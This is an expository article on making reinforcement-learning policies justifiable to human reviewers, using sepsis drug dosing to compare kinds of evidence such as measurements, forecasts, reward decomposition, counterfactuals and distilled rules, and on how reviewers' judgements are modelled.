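# Justifying Sequential Decisions with Evidence: Making Reinforcement-Learning Policies Checkable by Human Reviewers

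## What it means to justify an agent's decision

A reinforcement-learning agent is a computer program that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Even when it learns to choose well, people may be unable to confirm that a particular choice was right. Research on justifiable decisions aims to make this possible by attaching to each action a small amount of evidence that a person can check. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the action. Reviewers corroborate an action when they confirm, from evidence they can check themselves, that it was justified.

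Suppose the reviewer is a doctor in intensive care. Her patient has sepsis, and a program recommends a higher dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. She has a minute or two to agree or refuse. She knows that the program did well on average across past records, but she can't determine from that whether this patient needs this dose now.

### The sepsis task

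Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to acute organ dysfunction. Antibiotics treat the infection, but doctors must also keep blood flowing to the organs, mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors. Both do harm at the wrong dose. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that untreated low blood pressure can end in organ failure and death, too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke, and excess fluid accumulates in the body and is a known risk factor for organ failure. Doctors have no fixed rule for choosing the dose. Patients respond very differently to the same treatment, and Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* that there is no universally agreed treatment for sepsis.

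This dosing problem became a standard test for reinforcement learning through the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system analysed the records of 96,000 American patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Komorowski and colleagues scored treatments on a scale from −100 to +100 and computed the ones that maximised expected survival at 90 days. In a separate group of patients, they found that mortality was lowest where the doctors' actual doses matched the program's. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since patients whose treatment is easy to get right may be more likely both to receive the matching dose and to live. Festor and colleagues, several of whom had built the AI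 Clinician, later described it as a proof of concept that they never meant to be used as it stood.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, adopted the problem to study decisions that a reviewer can corroborate. They selected 18,585 patients from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive care records. Each patient had a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Slightly more than 6% of the patients died. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. The average record had 13 steps, or a little over two days.

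At every step the agent observes a *state*, which is the information it has about the situation. For a sepsis patient, the state is a list of 44 features. Forty are measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, systolic blood pressure, urine output and creatinine. The other four are age, gender, weight and whether the patient is on a ventilator. When staff took several readings within four hours, the state contains their average, or their sum for quantities like urine output.

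The agent then chooses an *action*, which combines a level of fluids with a level of vasopressors. Each treatment has five levels, either none or one of the four quartiles of the doses of it that doctors gave, so there are 25 possible actions.

After the action comes a *reward*, a number that scores how things went. Survival earns +15 and death −15, and along the way the agent pays small penalties when organ failure persists or worsens, or when lactate rises, which is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. (There is a wrinkle in the set-up. Sukovic and Radanovic name 90-day mortality as the outcome of interest but pay the final reward at discharge or death, and a patient can leave hospital and still die within the 90 days.)

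A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over the whole stay:

Return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Sukovic and Radanovic set γ to 0.99, so the 15-point reward for survival at the thirteenth step is worth about 13.3 points at the first. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Once an agent has good estimates of Q, its policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state. Training on these task rewards alone produces the baseline policy.

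The values in Q do not justify the recommendation to the doctor. The program could show her that the higher dose has a value of 9.1 and the present dose 8.7, but this only restates the recommendation in numbers. Each figure is an estimate of how two days of treatment will turn out, and she cannot check either one. She needs facts that she can look up on the chart and that matter to the choice by standards she already accepts.

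### Justification and explanation

Such a doctor could ask what made the program choose the dose, which calls for an explanation, and whether the dose is right, which calls for a justification. People often treat explanation and justification as the same thing, which causes much of the confusion about accountable software.

Hadfield's *Explanation and justification* treats explaining a decision as a matter of fact and justifying it as a matter of judgement. Hadfield gives the example of a loan officer who turns down an application while lying in an MRI scanner. The scan might reveal that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal. This would be a true account of the cause, but the applicant could do nothing with it, because a brain region is neither a good nor a bad reason for denying a loan. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a good reason by the rules of the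 market. Refusing on grounds of race is bad, and so is refusing because the officer staked the application in a poker game and lost. Telling good reasons from bad ones requires judging the decision against a norm.

The same difference between explaining a decision and justifying it appears at the bedside. Suppose an engineer finds that the program recommended a higher dose because someone had entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. That explanation is complete and correct, but the higher dose is still wrong. For another patient, the program recommended more vasopressor because of a pattern in sodium and chloride that no doctor would accept as grounds for it. But this patient's systolic pressure is 78, his urine output has almost stopped, and two litres of fluid have made no difference. A doctor would raise the dose on those facts, and they justify doing so even though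 they played no part in the program's choice.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated evidence matches what determined the agent's action. *Plausibility* is the degree to which the stated evidence convinces a person, faithful or not. For the second patient, blood pressure and urine output are plausible evidence but not faithful, because sodium and chloride determined the agent's action. Citing those two readings would be faithful but would convince nobody. Neither property is enough to justify a decision. A doctor can find the evidence convincing and still be wrong by her own standard, because nobody showed her the one reading that would have changed her mind.

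Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions are owed normative reasons, and that they can trust a reliable system on that basis even if nobody can explain it. They draw an analogy with the American federal courts, where an appeal judge assesses whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what moved him to rule as he did, which he may not know himself.

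Both sides of the literature concede that a justification cannot entirely ignore what caused a decision. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge. Hadfield accepts that causes matter wherever a rule governs how a decision may be reached, as anti-discrimination law does. The concession applies to the sepsis data too, because its 44 features include gender. If a policy gave women less fluid for no medical reason, there might still be respectable evidence for each dose, and a reviewer who saw only that evidence would never discover the pattern. A justification can therefore settle whether a particular action was acceptable, but reviewers need faithful explanations to judge whether the policy decides in an acceptable way and what it will do with the next patient.

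### By whose standard, and before whom

Writers disagree about where the standard for a justification comes from. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, locate it in the audience. In their account, explanations describe how a decision came about, while justifications give reasons that aim to make it acceptable to the person who receives it. They take this from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, for whom an argument succeeds when it wins the listener's reasoned assent. But a reviewer's assent doesn't guarantee that a decision is correct. If assent were the only standard, the most persuasive selection of facts would be the best justification, a conclusion that fails badly in experiment, as discussed below.

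Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, as Tajouri and colleagues recount their work, hold that a justification ties a decision to a norm outside the conversation. They link justification to contestability, the chance for a person to challenge the decision and have the challenge answered. Tajouri and colleagues use lending examples to show how a challenge tests a justification. In one, a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of her income, the regulatory ceiling. She objects that she has just got a permanent job, but the lender replies that the ceiling applies to everyone, and the justification stands. In another, the lender relies on a rule of thumb that people with more than two recent defaults tend to default again. The applicant answers that his defaults came from a short illness and that he has since repaid everything on time. The lender then has to reconsider,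 because the new fact undermines the reason for the decision.

Sepsis dosing has no equivalent of the 45% ceiling, so Sukovic and Radanovic use the dose that the treating doctor actually gave as a stand-in for the justified one. This standard is workable, but Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician because they thought doctors' dosing was suboptimal. A policy that improves on the doctors' dosing will sometimes have to depart from it, and the standard will count those departures as unjustified.

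Babic and colleagues would object to this project. They doubt that anyone can automate justification, because no number of descriptive facts determines which ethical principle to adopt. Their objection is fair against a system that invents its own standard. It has less force against a system that only selects facts and leaves the standard to people, although selecting facts also involves value judgments.

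A justification also needs someone to receive it. Gillis and Simons argue that who justifies what to whom should decide what form an explanation takes. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information, such as every weight in a hospital's dosing network, does not meet this definition because it does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

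At the bedside, the doctor is the forum that judges the program's recommendation, and her power to refuse the dose counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense. But his account of accountability concerns past conduct, whereas the doctor must judge before the drug is given. It also assumes that the actors are people or organisations, which can lose money, office or reputation. A program can't lose any of these, so the obligation to justify its decisions has to rest on the hospital or company that deployed it. Showing evidence on the screen gives a forum something to question, but doesn't by itself establish one.

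### Three demands on the evidence

According to Sukovic and Radanovic, the evidence that accompanies an action should reflect the underlying state of the world and be concise, containing only the most relevant information. It should also be hard to refute, in the sense that further evidence about the same state should not change the reviewer's judgement.

The first demand is easy to meet if it only requires evidence to be true to the state, since actual values from the patient's record meet it automatically. But Sukovic and Radanovic take the demand to include "the key information based on which an action was taken", which requires faithfulness to how the policy chose the action. Their method does not guarantee this, because the models that select the evidence receive the state, the action to defend and the evidence so far, but have no access to the policy's internals. The evidence they select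 can therefore be true of the patient but unrelated to why the policy chose the action.

Showing the reviewer the whole state would omit nothing, but it would fail the second demand. A doctor would face 44 values every four hours, more than 500 over an average stay, with no indication of which ones favour the recommended dose. A doctor who could reliably weigh all of them in a minute or two would have little need for the program. Sukovic and Radanovic note more generally that the state may be too large for a person to reason about, or otherwise incomprehensible. In their main experiments, they limit the evidence to six features, about 13.6% of the state.

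A short justification can mislead even when every reading in it is accurate, because whoever selects the features can pick those that best support the action. There are just over seven million ways to choose six features out of 44. For example, a low blood pressure reading alone makes a good case for giving a patient more vasopressor. But Festor and colleagues examined records in which doctors had left low pressure untreated, and found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate and to be free of sedation. They suggest that the doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. Showing those readings as well would weaken the case for the drug.

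Sukovic and Radanovic tested whether evidence that persuades a reviewer still does so after an opponent adds to it. They trained a model, without an opponent, to pick six features supporting the treating doctor's action. A judge model, trained to stand in for the reviewer, then chose whether the doctor's action or a random alternative was better justified. It chose the doctor's action 65% of the time when given six random features, and nearly 90% of the time when given the selected ones. In another test, a version of the selecting model offered three features, and an adversary added three more from the same patient's record to turn the judge towards the other action. Agreement with the doctor fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the selecting models had instead been trained by debate, taking turns against an opponent, agreement stayed at about 85% under a similar attack.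 Because the judge was a neural network, these figures do not measure how easily a real doctor would change her mind, but they do show that evidence can be persuasive on its own and lose that effect when someone adds to it.

Taken strictly, the third demand also conflicts somewhat with the second. If no further evidence may change the verdict, the verdict on six features must match the verdict on all 44, but the reviewer cannot reliably weigh all 44. In practice, one can only test whether the verdict holds when a determined opponent adds a few more features. Even that test covers only facts that the state contains. Festor and colleagues note that some patients, such as those with a traumatic brain injury, may have a clinical reason for a high blood pressure target, but brain injury is not among the 44 features. Six readings might strongly support cutting the vasopressor, and the other 38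 features might not change that verdict, yet the cut could still be wrong for a patient whose head injury the doctor can see.

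## What can serve as evidence for a decision

Sukovic and Radanovic take all their evidence from the patient's current state. Each evidence item, a checkable piece of information offered for or against an action, is the value of one of the 44 features. A designer could also offer forecasts, records of other patients, or a rule that approximates the policy. These kinds of evidence differ in how much a reviewer can check and in whether they help her compare the recommended action with its rival, the action she might take instead.

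### Measurements from the current state

Measurements take almost no effort to produce because the program already has them, so the work is in choosing which ones to show. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) recounts that early research on interpreting reinforcement-learning agents often used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an agent's input that most influenced its decision. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that explains agents with the help of language models. The system uses a form of Shapley-value attribution (discussed below) to estimate how much each state variable contributes to the action value.

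Whichever features the designer chooses, the doctor can check each value against the chart in seconds. She may still miss something, because the state holds four-hour averages. A patient whose mean blood pressure falls steadily from 75 to 55 is recorded as 65, the same as a patient whose pressure stays at 65, and most doctors would treat the two differently.

A more serious limitation is that a measurement by itself doesn't support any particular action. A systolic pressure of 78 supports raising the vasopressor dose only because the doctor knows what the drug does and what is likely to happen if she leaves the pressure alone. She supplies this forecast herself, which works well when a treatment's effect is quick and familiar.

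### When the benefit comes later

Suppose instead that the program recommends less fluid for a patient whose urine output has fallen and whose lactate has risen. Both readings seem to be reasons to give more fluid. The reason to restrict it is that the extra fluid would accumulate and leave his organs in worse condition a day from now, six steps ahead. If the rest of his chart looks similar, any six measurements will tend to support giving more fluid, even if the program is right.

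Evidence for a sequential decision may have to include a forecast, a difficulty special to this kind of decision. For example, a dose can be right because of a condition that the patient does not yet have, and the doctor can't look up that forecast on the chart. By contrast, when a program reads an X-ray for fractures, the fact that makes its answer right or wrong already exists, and a radiologist can look for it in the image.

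The same difficulty affects Sukovic and Radanovic's method, since their judge model receives only selected features of the present state. The judge may learn from doctors' past choices to associate certain readings with restricting fluid. Where it has not learned this, training a policy to prefer actions supported by such evidence could steer the policy away from treatments whose benefits come late.

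*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a checkable forecast. The paper uses shields, which are programs that block an agent's action when it carries too much risk. In the example, a moving agent is at position 3, four metres from an obstacle at position 7. The shield forbids the agent to keep its speed, because it would then be at position 5 after one step and would hit the obstacle within two more steps even if it braked. The user sees this forecast as an execution tree, a diagram of what can follow from the forbidden action.

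They define the risk of taking action a in state s, over the next h steps, as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. The last term is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The risk of keeping speed now is too high even if the agent brakes later, because the tree already assumes the safest possible action at every later step.

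A user who knows how fast the agent moves can check each branch of this tree. The check depends on a world model, which describes the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. An engineer can write one down for a simple driving task, but for sepsis someone would have to estimate it from hospital records. A doctor could then confirm that the forecast followed from the model, but this would not tell her whether the model was right about her patient.

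Forecasts also become less useful as policies improve. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) explains an agent's behaviour by comparing its path through the task with alternative paths. The comparison was informative while the agent was still learning, when its experience included both good and bad attempts. Once the agent was fully trained, most paths were nearly identical in quality, so comparing them explained little. A doctor choosing between two reasonable doses may face the same problem, because the forecasts may differ by less than their likely error.

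Another way to present a forecast is to spread the action value over time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits Q into the reward that the agent expects at each future step:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γ·E[r₁] + γ²·E[r₂] + …

For the patient who should get less fluid, splitting the expected reward by time could show a small loss over the next eight hours and a gain the following day. But the gain would be in reward points, and the sepsis reward gives most of its points when the stay ends, so much of the split would be one large figure at discharge.

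The doctor has some chance to check a forecast later. If the program predicted that lactate would fall, the next readings will show whether it did, and over many patients the hospital can record how accurate the predictions are. But that record covers only the actions that somebody took. If she gives the fluid, she never finds out what restricting it would have done for this patient. The forecast also depends on later doses. Q is calculated as if the agent will choose all of them, but in practice doctors will accept some of its recommendations and refuse others.

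### Splitting the value into components

A forecast of all 44 features over two days would overwhelm the doctor, and a single action value is too condensed to help her. Reward decomposition falls in between. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), divide the reward into named components, such as survival and organ failure, and have the agent learn a separate action value for each. The rewards add up to the total reward, so the expected returns also add up:

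Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from component c alone, if the agent takes action a now and then follows its overall policy. The reward for the sepsis task divides naturally into the final outcome, the penalties for organ failure and the penalties for raised lactate. Return to the patient for whom the higher vasopressor dose had a value of 9.1 and the present dose 8.7, and suppose that the components were as follows:

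| Component | Higher dose | Present dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | 10.4 | 11.0 | −0.6 |
| Organ failure | −0.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |
| Lactate | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | 9.1 | 8.7 | +0.4 |

The two doses have nearly equal totals on a scale from about −15 to +15, but they involve opposite trade-offs. The higher dose scores slightly better because the program predicts less organ failure and lower lactate, which together outweigh a slightly lower predicted chance of survival. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so a loss of 0.6 points is about two percentage points of survival, ignoring the discount for time. Many doctors would refuse that trade, but they couldn't detect it from the totals alone.

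Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent fires a craft's engines to land it. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. To guide its learning, it also receives smaller "shaping" rewards for things like approaching the pad and keeping its speed down. The trained agents landed reliably, but when the researchers looked at the components, they were surprised to find that the shaping rewards determined the decisions almost entirely. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even close to the ground.

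For tasks with too many components for a reviewer to compare, the researchers define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the action's disadvantages. In the table above, the disadvantages total 0.6 and organ failure alone contributes 0.7, so the explanation would omit lactate. It then adds the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages is necessary, which here is the loss in survival. The doctor would see that the program predicts less organ failure but some loss in survival. Unlike six features picked only to support an action, this explanation includes the main point against it.

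The components make sense together only if they all assume the same future treatment. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture or HRA, does not ensure this. It updates the value of each component towards

r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This amounts to assuming that the agent will go on to pursue that one component and ignore the rest. For a sepsis patient, the organ-failure figure might assume more vasopressor tomorrow while the lactate figure assumes more fluid, so that the total would describe a treatment that nobody could give. In a small grid game, Juozapaitis and colleagues watched an HRA agent stop directly below the treasure and walk repeatedly into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent's value for gold assumed that it could still go and collect some.

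Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total value, then updates every component assuming the agent will take that action. They proved that the component values become correct when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, which are required when a state has 44 continuous measurements. In the grid game, however, their network's values came very close to the true ones.

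Even when the values are correct, the doctor can't check the −0.9 for organ failure against anything. She can only judge whether the trade-off is acceptable, and only for the components the designer included. The sepsis reward has no separate term for the side effects of vasopressors, so no component would show them.

Researchers have not settled on a way to choose the reward components. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) left a systematic procedure to future work. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each component separately. This saves effort but cannot add a component for a danger that the original reward omitted.

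Reviewers can check components more easily when they see them together with measurements. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) computes a separate saliency map for each component, because different parts of the input may matter to each. In the sepsis case, the doctor could see the expected reduction in organ failure alongside the creatinine and urine readings that most affected it. She could then judge whether the prediction was based on sensible facts, though she still could not confirm it.

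### Past cases and training records

A designer might try to support a forecast with past cases. The program could search the hospital's records for patients with similar measurements and show the doctor which doses they received and how they fared. She could then check the records herself. But doctors tend to give higher doses to sicker patients, so a worse outcome on the higher dose may reflect the illness rather than the drug. Also, at the death rate of about 6% in the sepsis data, she should expect about one death among twenty similar patients, which is too few to show which dose is safer. The cases would be more useful for showing how blood pressure changed over the next few hours.

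Researchers have put more effort into a different question, namely which past records caused the policy to choose as it did. These records are called trajectories, each one a sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as a single patient's stay. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data would change the decision. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they proceed in five steps:

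1. Turn each trajectory into a list of numbers that summarises it, using a neural network.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Compute a summary of the whole dataset, and of the dataset without each cluster.
4. Train a new policy on each reduced dataset, keeping everything else the same.
5. Find the new policies whose action in the given state differs most from the original action. If there are several, choose the one whose dataset changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from it.

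In a simple grid world, three of ten trajectory clusters accounted for all the attributions, and some decisions depended on trajectories that had passed nowhere near the agent's current position. This finding is informative about how policies learn, but it limits how much trajectories can help a reviewer. A doctor who learns that the program chose a dose because of data from a very different patient has an explanation but no particular reason to accept the dose. The same information would be more useful to an engineer, who might find that the influential records all contained patient weights entered in the wrong units.

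The attributions look less secure in a harder task, the submarine video game Seaquest. The retrained policies chose a different action from the original policy in roughly 90% to 94% of cases, whichever cluster was removed, so a changed action is weak evidence that a particular cluster was responsible. Removing one cluster cut the estimated value of the starting state from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed only about 3% of decisions to that cluster. It attributed 57% to the two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least.

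Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world well to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, they picked one that the method had identified. The researchers conclude that people misidentify the real influences in the other 30%, but this assumes that the method identified them correctly. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found partial support for the technical claims but could not support the claim about human participants.

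In later work, *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that a long trajectory can mix several kinds of behaviour, so they attribute actions to shorter segments. For a patient, a segment might be the first twelve hours of resuscitation instead of the whole stay. In other later work, *A Snapshot of Influence* extends data attribution to agents that collect their own data while learning, and *TREX* (2026) applies trajectory explanations to agents with several objectives.

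### States in which the policy would act otherwise

A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation may want to know what would have changed it. To find out, the program searches for a counterfactual state, which is the state closest to the present one in which the policy would choose the rival action. It might find that the policy would have kept the present dose if the patient's mean blood pressure had been 66 instead of 58.

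An engineer can confirm the switching point by entering the new value and running the policy again. The doctor can then compare it with her own. If she would tolerate a pressure of 58 in this patient, she knows exactly where her judgment differs from the policy's recommendation. If the recommendation would flip after a trivial change in chloride, she has good reason to distrust it. But a sensible switching point only describes the policy and doesn't show that the higher dose is right. A policy can switch at a familiar threshold and still recommend too much of the drug.

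The nearest state may also describe a patient who could not exist. Systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure move together, so a search that changes only one can produce an impossible combination. In a sequential task, even a possible state may be one that no course of treatment could bring the patient to.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in the field. The survey cites RACCER, which looks for counterfactuals the agent could reach, and ACTER, which looks for sequences of actions instead of single altered states. A sequence can cover later steps, but it is then a forecast and as hard to check as any other forecast.

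### Rules distilled from the policy

A designer can also approximate the whole policy with a model short enough to read. To distil a policy into a decision tree, the designer runs the policy on many states, records its actions, and fits a small tree that predicts them. Each branch is a test such as "is lactate above 4?", and the path from the top to the final action forms a rule. Saulières counts 34 works that build readable substitutes for an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. Another 54 learn a readable policy directly, which avoids any mismatch between a policy and its substitute.

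In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles distilled sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III into shallow trees that almost always matched the original policies (fidelity of at least 0.998). Deshmukh and colleagues had argued that such simplification fails for complex policies. They could both be right, because if a shallow tree can reproduce a neural network this closely, the network's policy was probably fairly simple on those patients.

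Lan and colleagues also raised the policy's agreement with doctors from 0.231 to 0.906 and report no loss in its estimated value. The increase in agreement came from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the doctors' recorded actions, and not from the trees, which made the result easier to read.

Other policies need trees too large for anyone to use. Rieder and colleagues ran into this problem with shields, which may allow several actions in the same state. They therefore build one tree that sorts states by risk, and then a small tree for the situation the reviewer is examining. In the obstacle example, the small tree shows that braking is the only safe action because the gap is under five metres, and that keeping speed would also be safe if the gap were larger.

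A doctor can easily check whether her patient meets the conditions of a distilled rule. She can also notice when a rule conflicts with medical practice, and may spot a fault that affects many patients at once. But a distilled rule comes from the policy itself, whereas the regulatory ceiling on debt that justified refusing a loan came from outside the lender's own decisions. Citing the rule therefore amounts to defending the program's recommendation on the grounds that the program usually recommends the same thing. The rule justifies an action only if the doctor has independent reasons to accept it.

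### The kinds of evidence compared

No single kind of evidence gives the reviewer facts she can fully verify, a comparison with the rival action, and a view of later steps. A designer who needs all three will have to combine several kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Can the reviewer verify it? | Does it bear on the rival action? | Does it cover later steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | Yes, against the chart | Only through what she already knows about both actions | No |
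| Similar past cases | She can verify the records, but not that the patients are truly comparable | Yes, if some of them received the rival action | Yes, for those patients |
| Influential training trajectories | She can verify the records; confirming their influence requires retraining | Only by showing which data kept the policy from acting differently | Yes, but for other patients |
| Predicted consequences | Not when she has to decide, unless she knows the rules of the environment; later, only for the action taken | Yes, if the model forecasts both actions | Yes |
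| Value split into components | She can judge the trade-off, but not verify the figures | Yes, component by component | Yes, but as a sum over the whole future |
| Counterfactual state | An engineer can confirm it by rerunning the policy | It shows when the policy would choose the rival, not whether the rival is better | Not from a single state |
| Distilled rule | She can check that the patient meets its conditions; its match to the policy needs separate testing | Yes, where another branch leads to the rival | Not usually |

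## Collecting reviewers' judgements and modelling them

A program that learns to justify its actions needs far more judgements than a human reviewer such as a doctor could give. Researchers therefore train a judge model to score, in the reviewer's place, how well a set of evidence supports an action. The judge learns from examples of correct judgements, so its designers first have to decide what makes a judgement correct. They can base that standard on what experts did in the past, written guidelines, moral reasons, or what people expect the agent to do.

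### Recorded practice and written guidelines

Records of expert practice are the easiest source of judgements to obtain. The records Sukovic and Radanovic used contain about 240,000 dosing decisions. Qualified people made those decisions at the bedside, where they could see things the 44 features leave out.

Besides counting any improvement on the doctors as unjustified, this standard relies on records that contain the dose but not the reason for it. A doctor may have withheld fluid because the patient's lungs were filling up, or because a colleague had given him a litre just before the four-hour window began. The records also don't show how close the decision was. The doctor might have been equally happy with the next dose up, or might have thought it dangerous.

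Written guidelines are public and exist before the decision, so anyone can check a dose against them, as the lender could with the 45% ceiling on debt. For sepsis, however, they offer only general guidance, as Sukovic and Radanovic point out, and clinicians still have to devise a treatment for each patient. A guideline might set a target for blood pressure without specifying which of two neighbouring vasopressor doses will reach it in a given patient. It can rule out some of the 25 actions but will seldom narrow them to one.

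### Moral reasons

Some decisions involve conflicting duties, and there may be nothing in the records or clinical guidelines about which duty comes first. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, designed an agent that uses moral reasons to decide such cases. Her example is a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them.

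The robot stores its reasons as default rules, each of which links a fact to an obligation and holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. For example, if someone is in the water, the robot must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. When the robot can't obey both rules, a priority order decides which one applies. Separate components then make the robot act on its obligations, for example by blocking any move that would knock someone into the river.

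The robot learns these rules from corrections, case by case. At first it may have no rule about drowning people and drive past one. A moral judge (a person or group with the authority to correct the robot) then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds the rule and applies it whenever the same fact recurs. The moral judge can correct the priority order in the same way.

This kind of correction carries more information than a rejected action. If a doctor refuses a dose, the program learns only that the dose was wrong for this patient. If she adds that the patient is already overloaded with fluid, and that this is a reason against giving more, the program can apply the correction to other patients. The rules also determine what the agent does, so they give reviewers a faithful justification.

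Dargasz argues that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it, and that people can agree on such reasons without agreeing on an ethical theory. Deciding what counts as sufficient is hard. In one of her examples, a robot pushes one person off a bridge to reach another who is drowning. She says the robot is "arguably" reasoning soundly, but many people would disagree. A fixed priority order also ignores probabilities, although Dargasz accepts that our intuitions depend on how likely each harm is. It would suit sepsis dosing badly, since most of the difficulty there is about probabilities. Her experiments also used a rule-based program as the moral judge, so they don't show whether real people would give consistent corrections.

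### What people expect the agent to do

Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti and their co-workers have studied a standard based on expectations. They call a robot's plan *explicable* if it is close to the plan that a human observer would expect. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines this closeness by cost:

cost_H(π) ≈ cost_H(π_H)

Here π is the robot's plan, π_H is the best plan according to the human's beliefs about the robot, and cost_H is the cost a plan would have if those beliefs were true. This standard is appealing because an observer who sees what she expected needs no explanation, which helps when she has no time to read one.

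Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues tested the idea in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) by showing 20 licensed drivers simulated trips by an autonomous car. The drivers marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. They would accept a car signalling before it changed lane, for instance, but not after. The researchers trained a model on these marks to predict how explicable a new plan would seem, based on its distance from the expected plan, and then searched for plans that scored well.

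Ten people rated the explicable plans higher than the most efficient plans on all 13 new driving problems. In seven of the problems, the explicable plan was less efficient. The researchers repeated the test with a delivery robot, which could save trips by carrying a drink on the same tray as electronic devices. People gave low ratings to plans that did this, and every explicable plan was less efficient because the robot needed extra trips.

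The extra trips may well be worth making, since a drink can spill and the raters may have noticed a danger that the robot's costs left out. But people can also expect the wrong thing. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a car that can change lanes safely with sharp, calculated moves, which a passenger would think reckless because she couldn't drive that way herself. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the robot missed a danger or the person lacks a skill that the robot has. The expected plan may even be impossible for the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use it as a guide without assuming it is right, and the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) repeats this caution.

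In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) examine what happens when a human supervisor's beliefs are wrong. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has mixed them up. She wants the agent to reach the safe state, so she writes a reward function that favours the switch she believes leads there. The agent maximises the reward and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that produced the right outcome would look wrong to her, because she would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that in some cases no reward function can both seem right to the supervisor and produce the outcome she wants.

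It is still clear what she wants from the agent, so they represent that directly. An expectation in their framework consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number, which together limit how often the agent may visit those states. "Never enter the unsafe state" becomes a visiting frequency equal to 0, and "reach the safe state" becomes a frequency greater than 0. Both expectations make sense whichever way the switches are wired.

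The example shows a problem with any judge model that learns from preferences between actions. If researchers asked this supervisor which switch was better justified, she would confidently pick the wrong one, and the judge would learn her mistake. A doctor who misunderstands how a drug will affect a patient would pass on her error too. If researchers instead asked the doctor which condition she wanted the patient to be in tomorrow, she could answer correctly even if she chose the wrong dose. But someone would still have to predict which dose leads to that condition.

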